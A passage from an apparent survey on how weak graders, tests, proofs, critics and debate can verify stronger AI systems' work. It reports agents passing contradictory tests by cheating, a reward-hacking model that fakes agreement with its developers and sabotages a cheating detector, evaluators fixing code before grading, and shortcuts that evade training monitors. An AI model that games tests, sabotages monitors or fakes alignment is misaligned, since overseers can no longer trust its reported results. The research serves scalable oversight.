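Weaver uses a more flexible model and discards poor graders, but its estimates also assume that graders make mistakes independently. It still reached an average accuracy of 87.7%, about the same as o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason. Weighting the graders cannot remove an error that most of them share, and selecting among attempts cannot help if every attempt is wrong.

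### Whether a grader has found the error

A grader can reject a wrong solution without knowing what is wrong with it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets for measuring how often this happens. One has 191 difficult science questions, each with a right solution and a flawed one. Experts reviewed the flawed solutions and rewrote most of them so that the errors would be subtle enough to fool non-specialists. The graders had to accept or reject each solution and identify the first error in each one they rejected.

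| Grader | Flawed solutions rejected | First error identified | Right solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 53.4% | 62.3% |
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 61.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | 65.4% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 41.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 31.4% | 45.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did very well at rejecting flawed solutions in the first column, but it also rejected most of the correct ones. Much of its success may therefore have come from a general tendency to reject solutions.

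The middle column probably understates what the graders found, since experts can reasonably disagree about which error comes first. Even a model that could see both the correct solution and the flawed one matched the experts' choice only 73.8% of the time. A Claude model decided whether each grader's description matched the experts', and some of its decisions may also be wrong.

Graders did worst on explanations that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the flaw in 24% of these explanations, and a human programmer did so in 26%. The low human score suggests that some of the cases were ambiguous, but flawed reasoning also seems harder to spot when the conclusion is right.

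Whether a grader finds the error or only rejects the solution matters most when solutions are selected for passing the grader. A stronger model whose solution is rejected for its style or unfamiliar method can change that and leave the error in place. If the grader identifies the false step, the model has to fix or disguise it, which is harder.

### Written proofs

Graders have to find the error in a written proof, because often there is no final answer to compare. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) explains that this is difficult because, after one wrong claim, every later step can follow correctly from the one before, and nothing on the surface shows that the proof has failed. Lean's kernel can't check most proofs, because mathematicians write them in ordinary prose.

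In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Experts and AI graders marked the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. The researchers scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. AI graders given a reference solution and a marking scheme agreed with the experts at below 0.70. Without those aids, the best AI grader reached 0.53.

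Several graders were also too generous. Even with a reference solution, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 marks too many on average. Grading improved when the grader wrote a defence of every possible mark from 0 to 7 and then rated how fair each one was, with more attempts going to the marks that looked promising or uncertain. Gemini's agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63, and it now gave only about 0.3 marks too many on average. But the method needs a reference solution, which a new theorem doesn't have.

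Forty-eight solutions is a small sample, but studies of more advanced mathematics have found similar results. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that standard AI grading correlates poorly with expert judgement on university-level proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that leading models missed critical errors, and that the models best at writing proofs were not always the best at checking them.

Making a grader stricter can reduce false acceptances without making it more accurate. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a grading procedure that cut false acceptances of written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5 but also increased false rejections, so overall agreement with human graders did not improve. For proofs written as computer code, agreement rose from 54.2% to 63.3%, and both kinds of error fell when results were pooled across models. A grader can run code, which may explain why the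 procedure improved accuracy there.

### Graders as rewards

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that when a grader supplies the reward, training treats a wrong answer the grader accepts exactly like a right one.

A better grader reduces the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied training on medical and science questions, with a grader checking each answer against a list of criteria. The stronger of its two training graders agreed with a reference panel of models 92% of the time. During training, the producer earned credit for criteria it had previously failed. The panel rejected 15–21% of these new credits on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions. This share did not rise during training, so most of the producer's apparent progress was real, but a substantial part still came from grader errors.

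Training with a weaker grader can give worse results. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, training with a 4-billion-parameter grader stalled at a score of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter one. In another, the reward kept rising after about 450 training steps while the real quality of the answers fell.

Occasional checks by a more reliable judge can expose exploitation of the grader. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proposes auditing some of the answers and using the results to correct the direction of training. In simple simulated decision problems, this correction reduced exploitation and increased the number of correct answers. The method can work when reliable auditors are scarce, but it still requires someone who can tell which answers are right.

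### Training against a deliberate deceiver

Another approach is to train the grader on errors made to fool it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a small grader alongside two kinds of producer. The "helpful" producer was rewarded when the grader accepted its correct solutions, and the "sneaky" one when the grader accepted its wrong solutions. The grader learned to tell the two producers' solutions apart. Over repeated rounds, it became harder to fool, and the helpful producer's solutions became more accurate.

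The researchers then asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training progressed, people judged the helpful producer's solutions more accurately and the sneaky producer's less accurately, even though the grader became harder to mislead. The problems were grade-school mathematics, and Recchia and colleagues note that solutions became easier to check but modestly less accurate.

More recently, Ospanov and colleagues applied a similar idea to much harder problems. They had a model produce flawed olympiad proofs in bulk and trained graders on them. Training raised Qwen3.5-27B's agreement with the intended marks on such proofs from 0.36 to 0.47 when it had a reference solution. Without one, agreement rose from −0.11 to 0.06, which is still close to chance. Training on planted errors seems to help a grader compare a proof with a correct one more than it helps the grader find errors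 unaided.

### Grading the critique

A grader trained only to give the right score can learn to make up its reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek ran into this problem when they trained a model to grade proofs (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025). Experts scored a set of proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and the grader earned more reward the closer its score was to theirs. If a proof deserved 0, the grader could earn the full reward by giving it a 0, even if the error it described didn't exist.

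The researchers therefore trained a second grader to check whether the errors listed in the first grader's critique are real and whether they justify its score. The first grader's reward became the mark for its score's accuracy multiplied by the second grader's mark for its critique, so a correct score with an invented error now received little reward. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the second grader also gave those quality marks, so part of the rise could reflect critiques that had become better at getting high marks from it.

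Checking a reported error is easier than finding one, because the checker knows where to look. Shao and colleagues relied on this to replace human scoring in the last two rounds of training. The grader critiqued each new proof many times, and the second grader reviewed every critique that reported a problem. A proof got a low score if the second grader confirmed enough of these critiques, and full marks if it confirmed none.

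Checking a proof repeatedly helps a great deal with errors that the grader sometimes detects. If it has a 10% chance of detecting an error on each attempt, 64 independent attempts will find it 99.9% of the time. If it never detects that kind of error, 64 attempts are no better than one. Under the scoring rule, a proof with such an error would get full marks, and training on it would teach the next version of the grader to accept the same error.

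The system nevertheless produced excellent proofs. For the hardest problems, it kept a pool of 64 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and used the critiques to write improved versions, for up to 16 rounds. Human experts gave it full credit for five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition whose best human score that year was 90. The proofs of the fully solved problems had all passed all 64 checks. This is strong evidence that intensive AI grading can be a useful guide at this level, but the experts marked only the highest-scoring proofs, so they could not measure how often the grader accepted wrong ones in general.

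### Leaving the logic to a solver

Other researchers reduce what the grader has to judge, for instance by having a critic present arguments to it. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives part of the work to a solver, a conventional program that applies logical rules exactly. The system checks records of actions taken by AI agents, such as booking travel, rather than solutions to set problems. A language model turns the user's request into a list of conditions and extracts the relevant facts from the record. The solver then determines whether the facts satisfy the conditions.

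In one of their examples, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day of arrival if the agent books a flight. The agent spends $750 but books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel that starts on 15 March. A grader reading the whole record might see that the price is fine and miss the mismatched dates, but the solver will always catch the mismatch once both dates are written out as facts.

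The method worked best at detecting agents that fabricated results when they could not complete a task. With a 7-billion-parameter model extracting the facts, it was right more than 90% of the time about agents built on a 72-billion-parameter model. Ordinary AI graders became less accurate as the agents got larger, falling from 78–85% on the smallest to 62–71% on the largest. Perhaps the small model did well because it only had to answer narrow questions, such as whether the agent had opened a file it described, rather than judge whether the agent's account was convincing.

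With Claude Opus 4.5 as the grader, the method improved accuracy by an average of 28 percentage points on the fabrication tasks but only 9 on everyday tasks such as ordering food and booking travel. The verdicts counted as correct in these comparisons were majority votes of three leading models, so the figures measure agreement with stronger graders, which can also make mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the success to mathematical proof, because graders that wrote ordinary Python programs to check the conditions gained only about 9 points on the fabrication tasks. But once the facts in the Paris example are fixed, a Python program comparing the two dates would give the same result. Breaking the job into small factual questions may explain more of the improvement than the solver does.

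Most of the remaining errors came from the language model, which sometimes wrote the wrong conditions or misread the record. The solver cannot correct either mistake. If the model leaves the hotel rule off its list, the solver will check the trip only against the other rules.

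## Test suites and proofs for code written by AI

Code is easier to check than most other work because a verifier can run it. Developers write a test suite, a collection of inputs with the outputs they expect, and a program passes if it produces all of those outputs. This is still a surface check, because the tests cover only a few of the possible inputs, which are usually endless.

### A sorting function at three depths

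Suppose an AI system has written a function that should sort a list of whole numbers from smallest to largest. The shallowest check is three fixed tests, in which the function should turn [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3], turn [9, 4] into [4, 9], and leave an empty list empty. These tests catch a function that sorts backwards or returns its input unchanged, but they miss one that drops repeated values and turns [5, 2, 5] into [2, 5], because none of the test lists repeats a number.

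Property-based testing is a deeper check, which *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes as a lightweight formal method. The user specifies the allowed inputs and a property that should always hold, and a tool generates inputs in search of a counterexample. For example, a function sorts numbers correctly if it has two properties for every input list. No number in the output is larger than the one after it, and the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Both properties are needed, because a function that always returns an empty list has the first, and one that returns its input unchanged has the second.

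If the tool generates 10,000 lists of 20 numbers between 0 and 999, about one list in six will contain a repeat, so the function that drops repeats will fail almost immediately. A function that fails on a fraction *p* of such lists passes *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A function that fails on 3 lists in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, so passing them is good evidence that failures are rarer than that.

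Passing the 10,000 tests is no evidence about lists of 21 numbers, and the tests can miss very rare failures. A function that goes wrong only when a list begins 7, 7, 7, 7 fails on one list in a trillion, so the tests have about a 1 in 100 million chance of catching it. Few programmers would make that mistake by accident, but someone who wanted a wrong function to be accepted could introduce it deliberately.

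Random testing is still worth doing. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a shorter account of the same researchers' work, reports that an AI agent using this method found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most popular Python packages.

The deepest check is a proof for all inputs. Suppose the function sets aside the first number, sorts the rest the same way, and then inserts the first number just before the first value that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. An empty list is already sorted, and inserting a number into a sorted list like this gives a sorted list with that number added. So if the function sorts every list of *n* numbers, it also sorts every list of *n* + 1. This short proof therefore covers lists of every length, including those that begin 7, 7, 7, 7.

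The difference between testing and proof has mattered in practice. In 2015, after Java's standard sorting function had been in widespread use for years, Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to prove it correct and discovered that it crashed on certain very long lists.

A proof rules out only violations of the property it establishes. For example, if the proof shows only that a sorting function's output is in order, the function could still always return an empty list.

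### Four verifiers for training coding agents

Tests also supply the reward for training coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands to complete programming tasks. In *The Verification Horizon*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare four verifiers they used with Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models.

| Verifier | Task | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Fix bugs in existing software | Some tests didn't match the instructions, and agents found ways to pass without debugging | Filter out bad tasks and monitor the agent's actions |
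| AI grader that sees code and screenshots | Build web pages | Agents wrote longer and longer code, which raised their scores | Have the grader try out the page in a browser |
| Users' replies | Help engineers with daily work | Users rarely say when something is right | Train on what the replies imply |
| AI agent that inspects a whole project | Write a program from a description | The evaluator often read the code without running it, and sometimes repaired it before grading it | Give the evaluator more detailed instructions |

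The test suite results are the most informative. The researchers trained one agent with tests alone and another with a monitor that reviewed its commands, the files it opened and its internet use. The monitor reduced the reward for suspicious shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix for a bug. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer searched for new shortcuts, and the monitor's list of shortcuts grew.

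Without the monitor, the agent passed the tests on about 69% of tasks across three benchmarks, but the monitor would have flagged the passing attempts on 29% of tasks, leaving 40% passed cleanly. With the monitor, the agent passed on only 61% of tasks, but almost all of those passes were clean, so comparing the two agents by test results alone would favor the worse one.

However, "cleanly" here means that the monitor found nothing. A shortcut that the monitor didn't recognise would count as an honest success, and training against the monitor rewards the agent for learning such shortcuts.

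The evaluator for whole projects also remained a weak check. The researchers tested it by asking it to choose the best of up to four versions of a program and comparing its choice with the results of the original project's tests. Better instructions raised its success rate from 57.9% to 67.4%, but adding more rules lowered it to 59.6%. With the better instructions, the best model they tried, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 70.4%.

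Wang and colleagues call users the most faithful verifiers, because users know what they wanted. But the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most of the hidden defects in their code. A user who misses a defect and moves on to the next request looks the same as a user whose code works. In the Qwen data, 76.6% of replies after the opening request were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive, so most replies gave no clear verdict.

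The researchers argue from these four cases that no fixed reward stays useful as a coding agent improves. A verifier can only approximate what people want, and a stronger agent finds more places where the approximation is wrong. Developers must therefore keep improving the verifier along with the agent.

The test-suite and web-page cases support this, because both verifiers became less reliable under training. The other two cases mostly show verifiers that were weak from the start. The main experiment compares a regularly updated monitor with no monitor, so it can't show how soon a fixed monitor would have failed. Updating the monitor depends on a reviewer noticing new shortcuts, which is itself a verification problem.

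### Passing the tests without doing the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents get past tests with incorrect code. They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description, for example by requiring the answer 3 where the description implied 2. They told agents to follow the description, and to stop and report any wrong test. An honest agent should pass none of these tasks, so every pass can be counted as a false acceptance.

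GPT-5 attempted tasks that it could pass only by cheating. On tasks based on bugs in real software, it passed 76% when one expected value was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. These figures don't measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, where an honest solution can pass. GPT-5 is also several generations old.

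Letting agents end a task by asking for human intervention reduced GPT-5's rate on the contradictory tests from 54% to 9%, but changed Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero for the models tried, but also worsened their performance on ordinary tasks.

Zhong and colleagues also had AI monitors read records of the agents' work. The monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on puzzles but only 42–65% on the larger tasks, where they sometimes accepted a plausible excuse for code that contradicted the description.

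*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks they could complete honestly. The agents built 30 kinds of program, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. They could run a visible set of tests, which checked features one at a time, but not a hidden set, which checked the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query. The written specification required all of this, so a correct program would pass both sets.

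The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones varied widely. One database passed every visible test but 35% of the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates tended to be larger for bigger programs, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length.

Much of the gap that Zhao and colleagues call "reward hacking" looks like ordinary bad engineering. Deliberate exploits were rare, and agents more often wrote features that worked separately but failed together. This may explain an apparent conflict between the two benchmarks. Stronger models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench* but generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench*, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. More capable agents write better programs when they can, and they are also better at getting past tests that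 no correct program would pass.

Even rare exploits matter when a selection process favors them. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure ranked candidates by their visible scores, so it kept the later version.

More tests don't reliably fix this. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap for one database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points.

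A large test suite can also leave out a whole category of input. Zhao and colleagues examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed all of the more than 900 programs in a widely used compiler test suite, but only 83.3% of *SpecBench*'s hidden tests. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The original suite contained only valid programs, so it could not have exposed these failures.

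### What false acceptances do in training

A false acceptance does more harm in training than in ordinary use, because training makes whatever the verifier accepts more common. In one set of Qwen's training attempts, the agent retrieved an existing solution 4.3% of the time. The attempts that used retrieval passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. If each round of training made every approach more common in proportion to its pass rate, retrieval would grow from 4.3% of attempts to about half in 16 rounds, even though honest work also passes most of the time.

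A model that learns to cheat on weak tests can also start to misbehave well beyond coding. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about cheating on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training whose tests were vulnerable to cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious requests and to fake agreement with its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

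Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks helped more. It cheated just as readily, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This suggests that the harm came partly from the model learning to do things it had reason to think were forbidden. Because the researchers had told the model about cheating in advance, the experiment shows that cheating that tests accept can have these effects, but not how often it does in normal training.

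Agents can also pick up cheating from each other without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a verifier accept a teammate's cheat, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

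Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, so seeing the cheat may matter more than seeing it succeed. If so, a better verifier would solve only part of the problem.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

A proof covers all the inputs that matter, including those no one tested, but proofs used to cost too much for most software. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the minimal core of an operating system). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

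Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by using small test programs to run libraries on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The proofs extend this check to every input up to a fixed size, while OSS-Fuzz can try only some of them.

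EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 of these test programs, once compiled, exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A program makes a memory-safety error when it uses memory it shouldn't touch, which attackers can often exploit. An assertion is a condition that programmers write into the code as a safeguard. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, and to a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor.

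The number of possible inputs below that limit has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The proofs are also far too long for anyone to read, at 180 million lines according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) or a billion according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026).

A weak verifier can still handle proofs of this length by running them through a small proof checker, like the one proposed for Linux, instead of reading them. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again.

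Even by the lower count, Claude wrote 900 times as many lines of proof as the seL4 team. But the seL4 team proved that the kernel meets a detailed specification, while Claude's proofs establish only that the test programs don't fail in certain ways. A library that ignored its input and exited immediately would satisfy the same property. For an image library, the proofs show that a malicious picture can't corrupt memory through any of the tested entry points, but not that the library displays pictures correctly.

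Because these proofs concern compiled code, they hold even if the compiler has bugs. But they are specific to a type of processor, and most PCs and servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V ones. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published a week after Anthropic's announcement, presents a proof covering the whole execution of an x86 program under Linux. The companies involved believe it is the first such proof to be published.

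### Valid proofs about the wrong program

Claude found bugs in some of the libraries, including some that had gone unnoticed for years, and patched them before completing its proofs. In those cases, the guarantee covers only the patched version. Anthropic disclosed the patches, but a verifier may not always know that the producer has changed the program.

Quinn Dougherty and Max von Hippel's essay *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* (2026) describes a model that repaired a faulty program and proved the repaired version correct. The proof was valid, so a proof checker would be right to accept it, but the original program still had the fault. Qwen's evaluator made a similar mistake when it fixed code before grading it.

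In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, Jones (2026) warns of the same problem in mathematics, where a model may replace a question with an easier one without showing that the two are equivalent.

The method itself can also substitute a translation for the original program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude translate a software package into Lean and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They agree that the bugs were real. But the proofs are about the translation, so they guarantee nothing about the original package unless the translation is faithful. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification services, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to model the program.

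A fault can also lie in software that the proof assumes is correct. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes tested a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, on automatically generated inputs. The tests exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the verified program needs to run.

A verifier can prevent the simplest kind of substitution by freezing the program file before the producer starts work and accepting only proofs about that file. Making sure that the proof covers the right property is harder. "This program never crashes" takes one line to state, but a full specification of a database might take thousands, and a proof checker can't detect a missing line.

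## Weak AI judges helped by a critic or a debate

Most work comes with neither a test suite nor a formal specification, so someone has to judge it. DeepSeek's second grader relied on reported errors being easier to check than to find, and a critic might help a weak judge in the same way. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) used alphabetical sorting as one of its test tasks. Checking a list of 20 words means comparing 19 neighbouring pairs. If a critic reports that "evolve" comes before "estimate", the judge needs to compare only that pair.

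A confirmed flaw shows that an answer is wrong, but a critic's failure to find one doesn't show that the answer is right, because the critic may have missed something.

### The formats

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so a judge could follow an argument about a question it couldn't answer alone. Researchers have since compared several formats.

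| Format | Who argues | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | Nobody | The question and the possible answers, or one proposed answer |
| Consultancy | One system, for one answer | That system's case, sometimes with replies to the judge's questions |
| Debate between assigned sides | Two systems, for opposite answers | Both cases, usually over several rounds |
| Proposer-critic debate | A proposer defends its own answer, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it | The answer, the critic's view and any rebuttals |

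Consultancy has two versions. In the assigned version, researchers tell the consultant which answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time. In the open version, the consultant defends the answer it would have given.

In proposer-critic debate, the critic is free to agree with the proposer, so its decision to object is evidence that the answer is wrong, provided that the critic is good at telling right answers from wrong ones. When debaters are assigned opposing sides, every answer draws an objection, even the right ones, so the judge can't learn anything from the presence of an objection alone.

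### Critiques written by models

Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries of stories and articles. They asked some people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and others to look for problems. Reviewers who saw up to eight of the model's critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those working alone. The people who wrote the flawed summaries judged about the same share of the reviewers' criticisms valid in both groups (71% and 73%), so the assisted reviewers did not find more flaws by accepting whatever the model suggested.

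Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the planted flaws. The models also seemed to detect problems that they left out of their critiques, since they could often identify a summary as flawed without explaining why. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap was shrinking in larger models, which matters because a judge can't confirm an objection that the critic never makes.

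Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code. Contractors hid subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, and OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find them. To keep the bugs difficult, OpenAI asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT had an advantage because it had trained mostly on planted bugs. On mistakes ChatGPT had made itself, people still preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

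CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and its longer critiques listed more real bugs and more invented ones. A weak judge may reject good work because of an invented bug, or learn to ignore objections altogether. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. These contractors were competent programmers, and a less skilled judge might not know which comments to delete.

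### Judges who could not see the text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reports the best-known positive result for debate. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Two copies of a model argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text.

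| Judge | No help | Assigned consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates, where it helped the side with the right answer more, but less accurate in consultancy, where there was no opponent and it mostly made wrong answers more convincing.

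Khan and colleagues say that the result depends on verified evidence. Without the quotation tool, a debater defending a wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge could not detect it. The debates ended in claims the judge could check, such as whether a sentence appears in the text. When human judges chose wrongly, the most common cause was that the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually because it had picked poor quotations.

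### Judges who could see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In some tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In others, including mathematics, science and logic questions, the judge had the same information as the debaters and was weaker only in ability.

When a text was hidden from the judges, debate again helped all but the weakest, but every judge did even better when it read the text directly. When nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. GPT-3.5 gained slightly, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change, and the small Gemma 7B did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself.

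The gains probably shrink for two reasons. A judge who can't see the text starts near chance, so almost any genuine quotation helps, whereas a judge who has all the information starts from a higher score and has less room to improve. The debaters' evidence is also harder to use, because a program can confirm a quotation, but if two debaters disagree about a step in a calculation, the judge may lack the skill to decide who is right. Kenton and colleagues suggest another explanation, that models get much more training in answering questions than in judging debates, so practice at judging might help.

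Debate beat assigned consultancy on every kind of task, but this is a weak comparison because the consultant was defending a wrong answer half the time. The open versions, in which the consultant chose its own answer, are more informative. On the tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, the consultant chose the right answer 84% of the time, and judges were about equally likely to believe it whether or not it was right. When a second model had to argue against the chosen answer, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices but also some additional right ones. Debate therefore reduced false acceptances even where it did little for overall accuracy.

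### Five pairings of debaters and judges

If a critic is allowed to agree with an answer, no model is forced to defend a falsehood. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this format on 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from example grids. One copy of a strong model proposed an answer and another copy critiqued it. A weaker model, which saw the full problem and answer, then judged whether the answer was right. The researchers compared its verdicts with hidden tests for the programming problems and the correct grids for the puzzles.

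The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts them all scores 70% on accuracy but 41% on macro-F1. The table shows how much macro-F1 changed when the judge saw a debate instead of open consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge had worked through the problem itself, among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed.

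| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change with debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

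The last two changes could easily be chance. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B also depends on the prompt. The original prompt included an instruction to distrust the proposer's defence, which seems to have made the smaller judge overrule correct answers. With a simpler prompt, consultancy improved and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points, so the gains across the three successful pairings range from about 7 to 16 points.

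On those three pairings, debate lowered the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points compared with consultancy, while false rejections stayed about the same. Part of this difference arises because a proposer's defence makes a judge more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. The effects of the critic's opening were more mixed when compared with showing the judge only the answer. The critic reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 35 points for the Qwen judge and about 20 for the Gemini judge. For Opus 4.5, which had been rejecting many right answers, the critic increased acceptance of right answers by 33 points and of wrong answers by 8.5 points.

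Rebuttals had no measurable effect. On the successful pairings, a judge that saw only the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as one that saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. A second consultant defending its own answer didn't provide the same benefit on the two Qwen pairings where the researchers tested it. The benefit came from one independent check of the answer, which takes much less compute than a debate.

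Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at classifying answers than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less itself once a critic had spoken. The strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage wasn't enough for debate to help.

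The researchers call this a hypothesis that fits their data and caution that five pairings can't establish a general law. Both conditions failed on the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether one failure would be enough. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability may explain some of the difference.

A further test suggests that the gap between critic and judge matters. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model raised the judge's score with consultancy from 69% to about 81%, while the score with debate stayed at about 83–84%. The gain from debate therefore shrank from 14 points to 3. The smaller judge with a critic did slightly better than the larger judge without one, which is encouraging for weak verifiers.

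It is less clear how much the judge contributed to that success. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's opinion scored within 3 points of the critic, so using that opinion as the verdict would have worked about as well. A judge is useful mainly because it might overrule a bad critic, but these critics had no incentive to deceive it.

Results with other judges and tasks are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found no difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. Without special instructions, the judge started out highly accurate but became less so in both formats, because it abandoned right answers more often than it corrected wrong ones.

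### Consultants who may change their minds

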